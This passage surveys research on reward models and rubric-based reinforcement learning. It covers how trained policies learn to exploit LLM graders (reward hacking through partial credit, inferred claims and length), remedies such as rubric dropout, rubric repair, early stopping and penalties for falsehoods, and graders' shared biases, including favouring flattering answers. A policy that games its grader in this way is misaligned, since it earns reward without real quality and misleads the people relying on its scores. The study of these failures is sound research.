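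In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) select five safety rules from a pool of 100 for each pair of answers. They favour rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers differ most. A language model scores both answers on those rules, and the totals become preference labels for a reward model. In January 2025 the resulting 8-billion-parameter model had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. However, the rule on which two answers differ most isn't always the most important. A big difference in politeness could outweigh a small but dangerous difference in the instructions the answers give.

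By 2026 it was common to give each prompt its own rubric and use an LLM grader's score as the reward. This method doesn't need preference labels, but the policy can learn to exploit the grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. As with human labels, bias is more dangerous than noise because training can increase it.

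Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of this happens. They trained policies on medical and science questions using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria the policy had just begun to earn credit for, and counted a credit as wrong if three leading models all rejected it.

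| Grader used in training | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The stronger grader wrongly credited only about 5% of all criteria when tested on the starting model's answers. The rates in the table are higher partly because they cover only new credits, leaving out criteria the policy was already meeting, and partly because training reinforces any answer that earns credit, deserved or not.

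Both graders made the same three kinds of mistake: they gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answer never made, or accepted something on the right topic that didn't meet the criterion. The first kind made up about a third of the 53,447 wrong credits. For example, if a criterion asks for both a drug's dose and its main side effect, a grader might give full credit for the dose alone. Splitting such a criterion in two would remove that mistake.

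A better grader can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Even with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the starting model. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges without the rubric were also language models, so their preference can't be treated as ground truth. But it is more convincing because language models often favour longer answers, and these judges preferred the starting model even though gains in completeness tended to come with greater length.

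Several remedies act on the rubric or on how training uses it:

- **Hiding some criteria.** *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the policy can't rely on exploiting the same criterion each time. Removing 30% to 50% worked best.
- **Repairing rubrics first.** *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for exploitable defects in the rubrics and fixes them before training starts.
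- **Stopping earlier.** Mahmoud and colleagues found that a policy's own probabilities can show when training has stopped helping. They compare how likely the policy finds good answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. This measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models scored the policy highest, while the weak grader's score kept rising.
- **Penalising falsehoods.** A checklist that only awards points encourages a policy to say as much as possible. GAMUT deducts two points for contradicting a required fact and also counts the contradiction as two checks. An answer that meets six of ten checks and omits four scores 0.60. One that meets eight and contradicts two scores (8 − 4) / (8 + 4), or 0.33, although a plain checklist would put it ahead.

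Hiding criteria can't reveal a missing criterion. The GAMUT penalty applies only to falsehoods about facts in the rubric, so a policy could still invent claims about points the rubric doesn't mention.

### Removing a style preference

A company that still uses a reward model can train it further on pairs designed to weaken a preference for style. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour jargon and vagueness far more than people do. To correct this, they took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the label. They then trained the reward model on the edited pairs along with ordinary comparisons.

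On average, the reward models went from disagreeing with the human majority on 39.4% of test pairs to 32.5%, and their overall accuracy on RewardBench almost didn't change. The effect varied widely by feature.

| Feature | Change in conflict with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

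The small changes may be chance, since people judged only 100 pairs per feature. But there is good reason to expect some overcorrection. The feature appears in the losing answer of every new pair, which trains the reward model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. This helps when the model favors a feature more than people do, as with jargon. It does harm when the model's preference already matches people's, as with lists, or is weaker than theirs, as with agreement.

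If the guideline says that a feature should have no effect, the company could add it to the winning answer in some pairs and to the losing answer in an equal number. The reward model would then have to use other features to predict the label. Movva and colleagues did not need this balance when they relabelled refusals on LMArena, because they wanted the model to favour refusals of toxic requests.

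### Whether LLM graders close the gap

Several of these remedies replace the annotator with an LLM grader, which doesn't get tired and can reread the criteria for every answer. LLM graders seem to do well on narrow yes-or-no criteria. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them after weighting by importance. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity, rather than facts or explicit constraints.

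High agreement figures can be misleading when the standard is another language model. GPT-OSS-120B matched the three leading models in Mahmoud and colleagues' study on 92% of criteria. But against human graders, those leading models scored only about 80 out of 100 on a version of F1, which is roughly how well human graders match each other. Xie and colleagues trained a much smaller and cheaper grader on GPT-4o's verdicts. It was effective as a reward, but a grader trained this way will tend to repeat GPT-4o's mistakes.

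Rao and Callison-Burch compared three inexpensive LLM graders from 2026 with human labels. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and medical advice, the graders matched people on 70% to 80% of items. They did worse on criteria with several levels. For essays by language learners, human raters put 36% of scores in the top two of five levels, but none of the graders put more than about 4% there. On HelpSteer2, the graders matched 39% to 55% of human ratings, while a program that gave fixed ratings without reading the answers would have matched 60%.

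Some of the disagreement between graders and human raters comes from the raters, so it doesn't prove that a grader has departed from the written criteria. HelpSteer2's correctness ratings closely follow overall helpfulness, so a grader that applied the written correctness criterion strictly would give different ratings. The essay raters may also have followed conventions that the graders' instructions left out.

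A more worrying problem is that the graders often make the same mistakes. On all seven sets of graded criteria, they agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no reasoning. On the items where Jev was most confident but wrong, the LLM graders gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so almost as often. Human raters had disagreed about most of these items, so some of the "errors" are debatable, but the graders' agreement still can't be taken as independent confirmation.

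As a result, a panel of graders did not clearly beat the best single grader in any condition tested. Meta found that Gemini and Claude graders ranked 14 models identically on GAMUT, but this agreement doesn't show that the ranking is correct, because both graders could be wrong in the same way.

LLM graders have biases of their own when they choose between whole answers. The three graders that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested in 2025 differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they favoured flattering answers far more often than people did. How well a grader does also depends on its criteria. In RubricBench, Gemini did much worse with rubrics it had written than with rubrics written by people.

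LLM graders reduce random error more than systematic departures. They are most useful when a criterion describes something visible in the answer, such as an apology or a required fact, and people have checked the grader's scores on that criterion. A grader's bias affects every answer it scores, whereas an annotator's bias affects only that person's labels. A policy trained against the grader can also learn to exploit its bias over thousands of attempts.

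An LLM grader can decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to another grader or to trained annotators. When Rao and Callison-Burch passed Jev's uncertain cases to another inexpensive LLM grader, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader. Passing them to trained annotators might work better, but the study didn't test this. The annotators still wouldn't see the cases where the grader was confident but wrong, unless the company also sent them a random sample of the grader's confident verdicts.
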